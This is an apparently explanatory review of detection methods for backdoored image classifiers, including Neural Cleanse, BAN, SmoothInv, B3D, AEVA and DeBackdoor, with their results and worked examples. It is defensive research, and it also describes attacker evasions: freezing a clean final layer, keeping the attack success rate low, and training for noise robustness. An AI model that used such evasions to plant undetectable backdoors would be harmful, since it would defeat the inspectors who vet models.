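| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended noise | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warp | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
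| Pattern generated for each image | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Generated pattern, one source class | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse did better on patches than FeatureRE, UNICORN or either version of BTI-DBF. Xu and colleagues think patches leave a weaker trace in the features. On the patch model above, the features outside the mask could still classify clean images almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.26, whereas for warps and the other elaborate triggers the loss was above 2.2. A method that looks for distinct backdoor features can therefore miss patches, the oldest type of trigger. Neural Cleanse also detected every blended trigger, even though it penalizes large triggers, presumably because it found a compact pattern with the same effect.

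Across three network designs, excluding the last row of the table, BAN correctly classified 97.2% of the CIFAR-10 models, compared with 86.4% for the repaired BTI-DBF, 78.6% for UNICORN and 72.5% for FeatureRE. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 9.99% over BTI-DBF. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with ten models per condition, BAN made no mistakes and the repaired BTI-DBF missed one model with a warping trigger.

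BAN is also faster than BTI-DBF. It took 56 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 77 seconds for BTI-DBF, and 19 minutes on the ImageNet subset, compared with 97 minutes. FeatureRE took 298 seconds on CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 400 hours on the ImageNet subset.

These results depend on a fair amount of clean data. BAN used 1% of the training set for detection, which is about 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,600 for the ImageNet subset. Repairing a backdoored model took 5%. These images came from the same dataset as the suspect models' training images but were not used to train those models.

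The penalty λ also needs careful tuning. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask total was 7,898 with λ = 0.7, 597 with λ = 0.8 and 22 with λ = 0.9. BAN uses 0.75, in the middle of this drop. An inspector would have to find the right range again for an unfamiliar model, but she could do so without knowing whether it has a backdoor, because she only has to check the size of the mask.

### A few images per class: the data-limited TrojanNet detector

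An older method, from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), works with far fewer images. It computes two kinds of perturbation for each label k, each consisting of a mask and a pattern.

- The shared perturbation is the same for all images. It must change the label of every image outside class k, to anything at all, and leave the images in class k alone.
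- The individual perturbations are different for each image. Each must move its own image to label k.

If k is the attacker's label, both searches should use the backdoor. The shared search doesn't explicitly target k, but the trigger is an easy way to change every other class at once without disturbing k. For an ordinary label there is no common shortcut, so there is no reason to expect the two searches' results to agree.

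Wang and colleagues measured agreement between the two perturbations by calculating the cosine similarity of the features they produce in the layer before the final classifier. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each label gets one similarity per image, and the inspector flags the label if a summary of these values, such as their median, is above a threshold. The similarities clustered near 1 for target labels and scattered around 0 for other labels.

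The tests used five images per class for CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet, and two per class for traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.7, the method correctly classified 82 of 85 backdoored models and 84 of 85 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse got 48 and 54 right. The method judges a model by similarity rather than mask size, although both searches still favour small masks. Weaker backdoors were harder to detect, with the AUROC falling from 0.99 when the attack worked 99% of the time to 0.91 at 65% and 0.82 at 30%.

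These are results from 2020, on dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks, with no test on sample-specific triggers such as warps.

### One image: SmoothInv

With a single image, an ordinary trigger search by gradient descent finds adversarial noise, a faint pattern that changes the label of that image but has little effect on others. A large set of images normally rules out such patterns. Sun and Kolter ruled them out with random noise instead in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023).

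Their method, SmoothInv, first builds a more robust classifier G out of the suspect model F:

G(x) = average of F(D(x + noise)) over 40 random draws of noise

Here D is a denoiser, a separate network that cleans up noisy pictures. Adversarial noise is fragile, so random noise tends to destroy its effect, while a trigger that the model learned in training is more likely to survive. The gradients of G therefore point towards visible features of the target class, and in a backdoored model the trigger is one of them. SmoothInv then looks for the change p to the image that minimises

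−ln G_t(x + p), subject to ‖p‖ ≤ ε

where G_t is the averaged probability of label t. The length ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A limit of 5 allows 25 colour values to swing all the way from one extreme to the other. The search starts from p = 0 and takes 400 gradient steps, shrinking p whenever it exceeds the limit. There is no mask and no size penalty to tune.

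Sun and Kolter tested four backdoored models. The table shows how often each trigger worked. For the recovered triggers, the rates are averages over ten starting images. "Plain gradient search" is SmoothInv without the noise or the denoiser.

| Attacker's trigger | Its own ASR | Neural Cleanse | Plain gradient search | SmoothInv with denoiser | SmoothInv without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
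| Polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Square, 900 pixels | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Nine pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| One pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 99.5% |

The denoiser made the search worse. It helps G recognise ordinary noisy images, but it also removes part of the trigger, and the search depends on the trigger still working. In three of the four models, the trigger recovered without the denoiser worked more often than the attacker's own.

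SmoothInv constructs the trigger from a single image, but its evaluation used others. Sun and Kolter ran eight combinations of noise level and size limit and reported the one with the highest success rate, which they measured on other images. They also identified the target label by testing each recovered trigger on other clean images, where only triggers for the true target still worked. An inspector with only one image could not choose the settings or identify the target label this way. All four triggers were patches, and the experiments included no clean models, so they could not measure a false positive rate. Sun and Kolter leave full detection to future work.

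The method depends on triggers still working after noise is added, and some evidence suggests that they usually do. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* summarises a study called GRASP, which found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs. This makes triggers easier to find with gradient searches.

An attacker could try to remove that property. Sun and Kolter trained a model to ignore the nine-pixel trigger whenever noise covers it. This lowered the attacker's ASR from 99.3% to 92.6%, and SmoothInv still recovered triggers with an ASR of 88.8%. They also used a patch of random noise as the trigger. The denoiser erased it, but SmoothInv without the denoiser recovered triggers with an ASR of 65%, or 91% with a larger size limit.

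### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

FeatureRE has performed poorly in other groups' tests. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models across ten attacks and four datasets. It detected 43.7% of the backdoored models and falsely flagged 12.9% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it detected only 26.7%, and it took 14 hours on a 200-class model. Xu and colleagues had also found that its default settings failed even on patch triggers, and had to loosen those settings. The method seems to need retuning for each new kind of model, which is difficult for an inspector who has only one model.

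A version of the TrojanNet detector that uses random noise instead of clean images did even worse. Its AUROC was 0.99 in 2020, on 20 models per dataset, but in the 2026 comparison it detected 22.4% of the backdoors. We can't infer much from either result about the data-limited version. Yu and colleagues did not test that version, UNICORN, BTI-DBF, BAN or SmoothInv, so the best evidence on BAN still comes from its inventors.

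Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, looks for odd statistics in the final layer's weights instead of searching for triggers. After they calibrated it on hundreds of models that they knew to be clean or backdoored, it detected 97.2% of the backdoors in about a millisecond each, with a false positive rate of 0.95%. An attacker can evade it by taking the final layer from a clean model and freezing that layer while planting the backdoor, which cut detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs.

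Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, address triggers that cover the whole image or overlap the object in it. On face-recognition models, they found that Neural Cleanse tends to produce the target person's face instead of the trigger. Isolate Trigger works without a specified target label. Its first stage, Steps, pushes each image away from its current label and records the label it ends up with. Images from a backdoored class change label sooner and more often.

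The second stage narrows down the trigger's location. It measures how strongly the suspect model responds to small changes at each point of the image, subtracts the response of a clean model, and searches for the trigger only at points where the result falls in the middle range. Sun and colleagues reason that a network responds most to the object, less to the trigger and least to noise.

When the trigger was faint sine-wave stripes across whole traffic-sign images, Isolate Trigger identified 83% of the backdoored classes and Neural Cleanse identified 10%. When the trigger was a smile on a face, Isolate Trigger identified 99%. The other two methods in the comparison date from 2019 and 2020, so it doesn't show how Isolate Trigger performs against BTI-DBF or BAN. Isolate Trigger also requires the inspector to train a clean model, which a developer with only a few images cannot do.

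Isolate Trigger also found patterns that made clean models assign one label to 74% to 90% of images. Sun and colleagues call these natural backdoors and recommend repairing them.

| Method | Triggers it has detected or recovered well | Clean images in those tests | Main remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | Patches, filters, warps and generated patterns, but only in its inventors' tests | 10 per class | Trigger features are separate from ordinary ones |
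| UNICORN | Patches, blends, warps, fewer colour levels | 1% of the training set | Its limits are tight enough to spare clean models |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | Patches, blends, warps, generated patterns, fewer colour levels | Up to 5% of the training set | Clean predictions do not need the backdoor's features |
| BAN | The same as repaired BTI-DBF | 1% of the training set | Damage to the weights opens the backdoor |
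| Data-limited TrojanNet detector | Small shapes and watermarks | 2 or 5 per class | One fixed pattern works on most images |
| SmoothInv | Patches of 1 to 1,126 pixels | 1, plus others for checking | The trigger survives random noise |
| Isolate Trigger | Patches, stripes, several triggers at once, triggers that overlap the object | Enough to train a clean model | The clean model responds to objects as the suspect one does |

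## B3D and AEVA: searching without access to gradients

The searches described so far compute gradients inside the model, which a sealed executable or a web interface does not allow. B3D and AEVA, both from 2021, estimate gradients from the model's outputs instead. B3D uses class probabilities, while AEVA uses only the predicted label.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The inspector perturbs the candidate trigger at random several times and queries the model after each perturbation. She then averages the perturbations, weighting each by how much it changed the score. A perturbation that lowered the score gets a negative weight, which reverses it, so the average tends to point in a direction that raises the score.

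Suppose the trigger has only two pixels and currently gives the target label a probability of 0.40. The true gradient, which the inspector can't see, is (2, −1), so brightening the first pixel raises the probability and brightening the second lowers it half as much. She draws four random directions and, for each one, shifts the trigger by 0.1 times that direction.

| Random direction | New probability | Change | Change × direction |
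|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.3) | 0.61 | +0.21 | (0.252, 0.063) |
| (−0.5, 1.1) | 0.19 | −0.21 | (0.105, −0.231) |
| (−0.9, −0.8) | 0.30 | −0.10 | (0.090, 0.080) |
| (0.4, −1.3) | 0.61 | +0.21 | (0.084, −0.273) |

The last column averages (0.133, −0.090). Dividing by the step size of 0.1 gives an estimate of (1.33, −0.90), which is shorter than the true gradient but points only 8° away from it.

Subtracting the starting score makes the estimate less noisy. If the inspector weights the directions by the new probabilities instead of the changes, she gets (1.53, −1.60), which is 20° off. The two estimates converge as the number of draws grows, because random directions average out to zero, but four draws don't average to exactly zero.

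With two pixels, it would be simpler to change one at a time. Random perturbations are useful when there are thousands of values, because every query gives some information about all of them. But the estimates are very rough. With 50 random directions and 3,072 values, an estimate is typically about 83° from the true gradient, compared with about 90° for a random guess. The search can still make progress because the errors partly cancel over many steps.

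### B3D: adjusting the odds that a pixel belongs to the patch

*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Neural Cleanse objective, including the penalty on mask size. B3D therefore also uses cross-entropy as its proxy for the attack success rate, and one image that is hard to flip can still dominate the loss.

B3D treats each pixel as either inside the patch or outside it, whereas Neural Cleanse allows fractional mask values. B3D searches by adjusting the probabilities from which it draws masks and patterns.

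- Each pixel has a mask parameter θm. The function g(θ) = (tanh θ + 1)/2 turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, and B3D draws a mask by flipping a biased coin for every pixel.
- Each colour value has a pattern parameter θp. B3D draws a pattern by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to these parameters, then applying g to keep the result between 0 and 1.

One step of the search works as follows, where F is the loss on a batch of clean images.

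1. Draw 50 masks m and compute F for each, using the current pattern. The gradient estimate for the mask parameters is the average of F·2(m − g(θm)).
2. Draw 50 noise vectors ε and compute F for each perturbed pattern, using the current mask probabilities as the mask. The gradient estimate for the pattern parameters is the average of F·ε/σ.
3. Feed both estimates to Adam, the optimiser that Neural Cleanse uses with true gradients.

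If a pixel's probability of being in the patch is 0.5, masks that include it get a weight of 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, and masks that leave it out get 2(0 − 0.5) = −1. If two masks with the pixel have losses of 1.0 and 1.2, and two without it have losses of 2.0 and 2.2, the gradient estimate is (1.0 + 1.2 − 2.0 − 2.2)/4 = −0.5. The search moves against the gradient to reduce the loss, so it raises the pixel's probability.

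B3D weights each draw by its loss rather than by the change in loss, although this is the noisier choice in the two-pixel example. Dong and colleagues still found that using 20 to 100 draws gave similar results. They adapted the method from Natural Evolution Strategies, an existing optimiser that also rescales each gradient according to the shape of the distribution being sampled. For a mask pixel, this means dividing by 4g(1 − g), which is close to zero once the search has nearly settled on including or excluding the pixel. They dropped the rescaling because it would make the steps unstable.

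### B3D with synthetic images

A variant called B3D-SS works without clean images. Random noise alone is not an adequate substitute for them, because the model may give most noise images the same label. If it classifies nearly all of them as "frog", the search finds that almost no trigger is needed to produce "frog", and that label looks backdoored even in a clean model.

Dong and colleagues therefore make a balanced set. They start with random images for each class and use the same kind of gradient estimate to alter each image until the model assigns it to that class. They made 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs. This method failed on ImageNet photographs, which have about 50 times as many pixels, so Dong and colleagues used pictures from BigGAN, an existing image generator, instead. An inspector needs a suitable generator to do the same for another kind of large image.

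### What B3D detected

The tests all used small ResNet-18 networks. The table gives the number of models that each method flagged and, in brackets, the number in which it flagged only the true target label.

| Models | B3D | B3D-SS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 50 clean | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10: 50 with a 1×1 trigger | 48 (36) | 50 (35) | 49 (40) |
| CIFAR-10: 50 with a 2×2 trigger | 50 (47) | 49 (47) | 49 (47) |
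| CIFAR-10: 50 with a 3×3 trigger | 49 (47) | 49 (47) | 50 (49) |
| Traffic signs: 43 clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs: 43 with a 1×1 trigger | 43 (10) | 43 (12) | 43 (14) |
| Traffic signs: 43 with a 2×2 trigger | 43 (27) | 43 (25) | 43 (27) |
| Traffic signs: 43 with a 3×3 trigger | 43 (34) | 43 (33) | 43 (39) |
| Ten ImageNet classes: 50 clean | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten ImageNet classes: 150 with a 15×15 trigger | 142 (141) | 142 (135) | 144 (143) |

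Losing access to the gradients barely reduced detection accuracy in these tests. B3D correctly classified 97.5% of the CIFAR-10 models, all the traffic-sign models and 96% of the ImageNet models. Finding the right label was harder with tiny triggers. On traffic signs with a one-pixel trigger, B3D flagged extra labels in 33 of 43 models. Dong and colleagues think that training a network on a trigger for one label can accidentally create backdoors to others.

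All these triggers are small. Even the 3×3 square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the 15×15 pattern covers less than 0.5% of an ImageNet image, so the experiments provide no evidence on large patches. The one blended attack tested mixed a 3×3 square into the image at 20% strength, and B3D detected all 50 models. That patch is also small, so the result does not carry over to overlays that cover the whole image.

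Despite the "limited data" in the paper's title, B3D used 10,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, 12,630 for traffic signs and 500 for ImageNet. Dong and colleagues did not vary these numbers. Their ImageNet test, with 50 images per class, comes closest to the situation of a developer who has only a few clean images.

On CIFAR-10, B3D raised fewer false alarms than Neural Cleanse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to Neural Cleanse's fractional masks, which can spread faintly over a large area and still have a small total size. In one clean model, such a mask made an ordinary label look like an outlier. B3D rarely produces these masks because its probabilities tend to settle near 0 or 1. But B3D lost this advantage on a second network design, VGG-16. There, each method falsely flagged one of 50 clean models, and Neural Cleanse was slightly more accurate overall, at 98.5% against 97.0%.

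For both methods, Dong and colleagues added a rule to the usual outlier test, which they had found unreliable with few classes. The rule flagged any label whose mask was smaller than a quarter of the median.

An inspector who decides to use a backdoored model anyway can use the recovered trigger to filter its inputs. She pastes the trigger onto each incoming image and compares the model's probabilities before and after. They change a great deal unless the image already carries the attacker's trigger, so she rejects images for which they barely change. With B3D's triggers, this test separated clean from triggered images with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00 on the three datasets.

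### AEVA: estimating gradients from labels alone

In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) considered a model that returns only its predicted label. (This is a different Guo from the one who co-wrote TABOR.) B3D cannot work on such a model because it needs probabilities to compute its loss.

AEVA takes its gradient estimate from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), a method for fooling classifiers. The inspector starts from an image on the decision boundary, where a tiny change can determine whether the model outputs the target label. She perturbs the image at random many times, weights each perturbation +1 if the model outputs the target label and −1 if it doesn't, and averages the weighted perturbations to estimate the gradient.

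With the four directions from the earlier example, the weights at the boundary would be +1, −1, −1 and +1. The average of the weighted directions is (0.75, −0.33), which is only 3° from the direction of the true gradient, though its length doesn't reflect the gradient's length. Chen and colleagues proved that, at the boundary, the expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as the perturbations shrink.

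The method fails far from the boundary. None of the four perturbations changes the label there, so all four weights are −1 and the average depends only on which directions the inspector happened to draw.

The defender can easily bring a single image to the decision boundary. She mixes it with another image that the model already assigns to the target label, and uses binary search to find the proportion at which the predicted label changes. A trigger search has to use the same trigger on many images, and nearly all of them would have to be at the boundary at once. Guo and colleagues considered this too hard to arrange, so they replaced the trigger search with an easier problem.

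### From a trigger to an adversarial perturbation

If we write μ for m·p, the patch formula (1 − m)·x + m·p becomes x + μ − m·x. AEVA drops the last term and adds μ to the image, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, so the mask is no longer a separate unknown.

Dropping the term changes the loss by a limited amount. Pixel values are at most 1, so m·x is no larger than the mask. If C is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in any pixel value, then

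(trigger loss) ≤ (average loss on x + μ) + C·(number of values that μ changes)

A μ that changes few values and reaches the target label therefore also guarantees a low trigger loss. Counting changed values makes the optimisation intractable, so AEVA penalises the sum of their absolute sizes and minimises

(loss on x + μ) + λ·|μ|

The bound is a reason to try this objective, but it guarantees little. In a deep network, C may be so large that the right-hand side is far above any loss that matters. The derivation also treats the number of values that μ changes as equal to the mask size, which is false for black triggers. If p is 0, μ is also 0, even though the patch blacks out part of the image. The search can still darken pixels because μ can be negative, but the inequality doesn't cover this case. AEVA also ends up computing a separate μ for each image, so nothing forces the perturbations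 to match across images as a trigger would.

### Why the perturbation gathers at the trigger

An attacker stamps the same trigger on many kinds of pictures and gives them all one label. Only the trigger's pixels predict the label among those pictures. A model trained on enough of them relies mostly on those pixels to predict the label, so changing those pixels is the most efficient way to push a new image towards it.

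Guo and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger's area falls to zero as the number of triggered training examples grows without limit. They proved a similar result, on average over images, for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similar training examples. Neither proof applies to an ordinary deep network, and the attacks in their experiments poisoned only about 10% of the training data.

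AEVA tested a real backdoored network, a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 4×4 trigger covering at most 1.6% of the picture. The perturbation for the target label had a sharp spike, while the perturbations for other labels were spread out.

AEVA measures the spike by dividing the size of each change by the sum of all the sizes, then taking the largest share, called the peak. A perturbation that changes four pixels by 0.1 each has a peak of 0.25. One that changes a single pixel by 0.34 and three others by 0.02 each has a peak of 0.85.

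### From single peaks to a score

One image is not enough to identify the target label. In a sample of 1,000 perturbations from this experiment, about 47% of the peaks for the target label fell within the range of peaks for clean labels. Some images are easy to push into another class without using the backdoor.

Taking the largest peak over several images helps a lot. If each image has a 47% chance of staying inside the clean range, the chance that six images all do so is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the images are independent and the clean range is fixed, but the images share one model and the largest clean peak tends to rise as the inspector tries more images.

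For each label, the full procedure is:

1. Take 40 clean images from every other class.
2. Find a perturbation that moves each image to the label, and record its peak.
3. Keep the largest peak from each class and add these up. The sum is the label's score.
4. Apply the outlier test to the scores and flag a label if its anomaly index is above 4.

The search itself needs one model and 400 images for CIFAR-10. But Guo and colleagues chose the threshold of 4 using a validation set of models they knew to be clean or backdoored, and the developer doesn't have such a set.

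AEVA was tested on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets, with 60 backdoored models per attack. A backdoored model counted as correctly identified only if AEVA flagged the target label and no others.

| Dataset | 4×4 patch | 4×4 patch at 10% strength | Poisoned images with correct labels | Hard-to-see trigger | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
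| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 96.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The paper summarises these results as an accuracy of at least 86.7%, the lowest figure in the table. AEVA performed well for a method that uses only the model's predicted labels. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 patches was 0.930, compared with 0.976 for Neural Cleanse and 0.999 for the data-limited TrojanNet detector. For TinyImageNet patches, its AUROC was 0.988, compared with 0.956 for Neural Cleanse and 0.999 for the TrojanNet detector.

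### Larger triggers and several triggers at once

A larger trigger spreads the perturbation over more pixels, which lowers the peak. On TinyImageNet, accuracy stayed at 71.7% or higher for triggers smaller than 14×14, but larger patches escaped detection. A 14×14 trigger covers 4.8% of a 64×64 image, about a quarter of the limit for Neural Cleanse on traffic signs.

Several triggers for one label have the same effect, because the perturbations no longer concentrate in one place. Accuracy was 81.7% with two 4×4 triggers and 48.3% with three. Guo and colleagues largely fixed this by summing the five largest shares instead of using only the largest, which raised accuracy to 93.3% and 88.3% without affecting the results for clean models. They did not report whether this also helps with large patches.

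The outlier test fails when several labels have triggers, as it does in Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was at least 78.3% when fewer than three of the ten labels had backdoors. Guo and colleagues argue that extra backdoors make a model less accurate, which could reveal the attack. In their TinyImageNet test, backdoors in more than 14 of the 200 labels lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points. This is a weak deterrent because a developer who has never seen a clean version of the model would hardly notice the loss.

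### Do faint, dense triggers make a model unusable?

A faint overlay on the whole image also produces no sharp peak. Guo and colleagues set such attacks aside as impractical. They argue that if a trigger changes every pixel only slightly and still flips the label, the model's output must be very sensitive to small changes. Every clean image would then lie near the decision boundary, and a little random noise would push it across.

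They tested this on CIFAR-10 with overlays at 10% strength, adding random noise of up to 0.025 per pixel value to clean images.

| Area of the trigger | Clean images misclassified after adding noise |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 67.8% |
| 16×16 | 6.42% |
| 4×4 | 1.41% |
| 2×2 | 0.24% |
| No trigger (clean model) | 0.2% |

The figure for whole-image triggers is striking, but the theoretical argument does not guarantee it, because a model can respond strongly to one coordinated pattern and hardly at all to noise. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on all 3,072 values of an image, and a trigger moves each value by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score. The effects add up to 3,072 × 0.05, or about 154 units. If each value instead moves at random by up to 0.025 either way, most of the effects cancel and the typical total is 0.8 units.

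Whole-image blended attacks also work in practice. Examples include the Hello Kitty overlay from 2017 and the blended attacks on four image datasets in the public test set of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Popovic and colleagues used that test set to evaluate DeBackdoor. Nobody appears to have measured how models with these backdoors react to noise, so some may be as fragile as the ones Guo and colleagues trained. But a fragile attack can still pass a check on ordinary clean images.

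An inspector could add noise to her images as a quick extra test, and a large jump in errors would be a good reason for suspicion. An attacker who expects this could presumably include noisy images with correct labels in the training data. B3D and AEVA also have trouble with warped triggers, not just faint ones. Popovic and colleagues found that AEVA performed close to chance on warped triggers and that B3D beat chance only on MNIST.

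### Trying likely triggers directly

*An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tries triggers from two known families, single-colour polygons and photo filters, and observes the model's output scores. It does not estimate gradients.

In tests, changing the shape of a working polygon trigger left 80% to 100% of its effect, and its exact position mattered little within some areas of the picture. Changing its colour or size could make the difference between 0% and 100%. The method therefore replaces every polygon with a square, puts it in one of a few fixed places, and tries nine sizes in a random colour. It flags the model if enough of these squares cause confident mistakes.

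A single random colour exposed a backdoored model 54% of the time. Four independent colours would raise this to about 96%. Zhang and colleagues stop at four because more would cause too many false alarms on clean models.

If no polygon works, the method applies five Instagram filters to the images of each class. It flags the model if one filter makes it assign most images of one class to another label. The method tries polygons first because they sometimes trigger a filter backdoor, while no filter triggered a polygon backdoor in these experiments.

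On 288 models from the third round of the TrojAI programme, with 10 or 20 example images per class, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90. ABS, a detector that inspects individual neurons, reached 0.91 with full access to the model. The average search took about 22 minutes.

This success depends on knowing which kinds of trigger to try. The attackers in the experiment used the same five filters as the detector, and all their polygons had a single colour. The detector might have missed a sixth filter or a two-coloured polygon. Within these kinds of trigger, though, guessing works well because many different colours and shapes activate the same backdoor.

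## DeBackdoor: a continuous attack success rate and a random search

B3D and AEVA don't need the model's gradients, but they look mainly for small patches and rely on the outlier test, which fails when many labels have backdoors. DeBackdoor, which Popovic and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, searches for several kinds of trigger and scores each one by its success rate alone, without comparing labels. It changes the trigger at random, runs the model again, and usually keeps the change only if the trigger works better.

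### Optimising the success rate itself

Neural Cleanse and B3D look for a trigger that is both effective and small, and use a penalty to balance the two aims. DeBackdoor instead has the inspector set a hard limit on how much the trigger may change an image, and maximizes only the success rate within that limit.

The reasoning is that attackers want a high ASR, usually 95% or more, so a backdoored model must contain a trigger that achieves one. Popovic and colleagues call this a core principle of all backdoor attacks and think attackers cannot easily get around it. But Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, found that an attacker can deliberately keep the ASR low, in which case DeBackdoor misses the backdoor. (Yu is also one of DeBackdoor's inventors.)

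The recovered trigger doesn't have to resemble the attacker's. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) counts a search as successful if it returns any permitted trigger whose ASR reaches a chosen threshold. This is easier than finding the original trigger because training a backdoor into a model tends to make it respond to other patterns too. On CIFAR-10, Popovic and colleagues compared the textures of the attackers' patches with those of the recovered ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.02, barely above the 0.01 for random textures, yet the recovered patches usually had a higher ASR than the originals.

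### The continuous attack success rate

ASR changes only in jumps, so Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version, the continuous attack success rate (cASR). They first compute each triggered image's margin δ, which is the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. The margin is positive when the model gives the target label and negative when it doesn't. In the earlier stop-sign example, a change that left the ASR the same raised the margin from −0.60 (0.10 − 0.70) to −0.12 (0.40 − 0.52).

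The cASR is the average over the clean samples of

1 / (1 + exp(−λ·δ))

This fraction is a smooth step function, and λ controls how steep the step is. It is close to 0 when λ·δ is very negative, 0.5 when the margin is zero, and close to 1 when λ·δ is large and positive. At λ = 0, every image scores 0.5, so the cASR is 0.5 for any trigger. As λ goes to infinity, the score approaches 1 for every image with a positive margin and 0 for every image with a negative margin, so the cASR approaches the ordinary ASR.

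Suppose a trigger gives three images the margins 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1. It succeeds on two of them, so the ASR is 2/3. At λ = 20, the images score 1.00, 0.98 and 0.12, and the cASR is 0.70. If a small change to the trigger raises the last margin to −0.05, that image's score rises to 0.27 and the cASR to 0.75, but the ASR is still 2/3. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ.

| λ | cASR when the last margin is −0.1 | cASR when the last margin is −0.05 |
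|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 0.719 |
| 20 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 200 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Infinity (ordinary ASR) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At λ = 200, the step is so steep that the improvement disappears again. A moderate λ keeps cASR close to ASR while still registering small changes. Popovic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9998 between the two measures when λ is well chosen.

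To calculate a margin, the inspector needs the model's class probabilities, as in B3D. A list of the few most likely labels is not enough, because the target label is unlikely to be among them early in the search.

### Comparison with cross-entropy

A single image that is hard to flip can dominate cross-entropy, the proxy in Neural Cleanse and B3D. The table adds cASR at λ = 20 to the earlier example of candidate triggers on ten images. Trigger A succeeds on nine images and fails badly on the tenth, while Trigger B narrowly fails on all ten.

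| Trigger | Average cross-entropy (lower is better) | cASR (higher is better) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.90 | 90% |
| A after more optimisation | 0.51 | 0.90 | 90% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0% |

Unlike cross-entropy, cASR rates A far above B. It also barely changes during the extra optimisation of A, because each image's score is limited to between 0 and 1 and the tenth image's score stays near 0.

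This has a drawback at the start of a search, when every image may be as hard to flip as that tenth one. If a random trigger leaves all margins at −0.99 and a change raises them to −0.90, the cASR at λ = 20 rises from about 0.000000003 to 0.000000015. That gain is too small to guide a search that tolerates much larger losses. At λ = 5, the cASR rises from 0.007 to 0.011. A lower λ therefore makes early progress easier to detect, but approximates ASR less accurately.

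Popovic and colleagues attribute DeBackdoor's better results than AEVA's and B3D's partly to cASR. Their evidence is that detection got much worse when they raised λ, which they say makes the search more like those two methods. That comparison is reasonable for AEVA, which sees only labels, but not for B3D, whose cross-entropy loss also varies smoothly. In their ablation study, they varied the number of images, the number of search steps and λ one at a time. They did not test DeBackdoor with cross-entropy instead of cASR, so the study can't show how much cASR contributes compared with the rest of the method.

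### An unexplained value of λ

In the ablation study, detection was best at λ = 0.6. Popovic and colleagues ran this test on part of the Trojan Detection Challenge data and used fewer search steps than usual, because every setting would have reached an AUROC of 1 with enough steps. They therefore chose λ based on a shorter search, and the best value for a full-length search might differ.

A bigger problem is that no model could reach the 95% cut-off under the printed formula with λ = 0.6. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so each image must score between 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), which is 0.354, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), which is 0.646. Every cASR should therefore lie between about 35% and 65%.

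The reported scores cover a much wider range, with averages for groups of models running from 10.2% to 99.9%. Reaching 99.9% with probability margins would require a λ of at least 6.9, even if every margin were 1. Riaz and Yu later reported DeBackdoor scores between 0.02 and 1.00, which are also impossible at λ = 0.6. The correlation of 0.9998 doesn't explain this, since a score that ran from 35% to 65% could correlate just as well with ASR.

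The published descriptions of DeBackdoor do not make clear which scale the experiments used for the margins. They may have been in percentage points, from −100 to 100, or differences between raw scores, the unbounded numbers that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. If every image has the same margin, a cASR of 95% at λ = 0.6 requires a margin of about 4.9. In percentage points, this is a small lead for the target label, such as 50% against 45.1%. In raw scores, it makes the target label about 135 times as probable as the runner-up.

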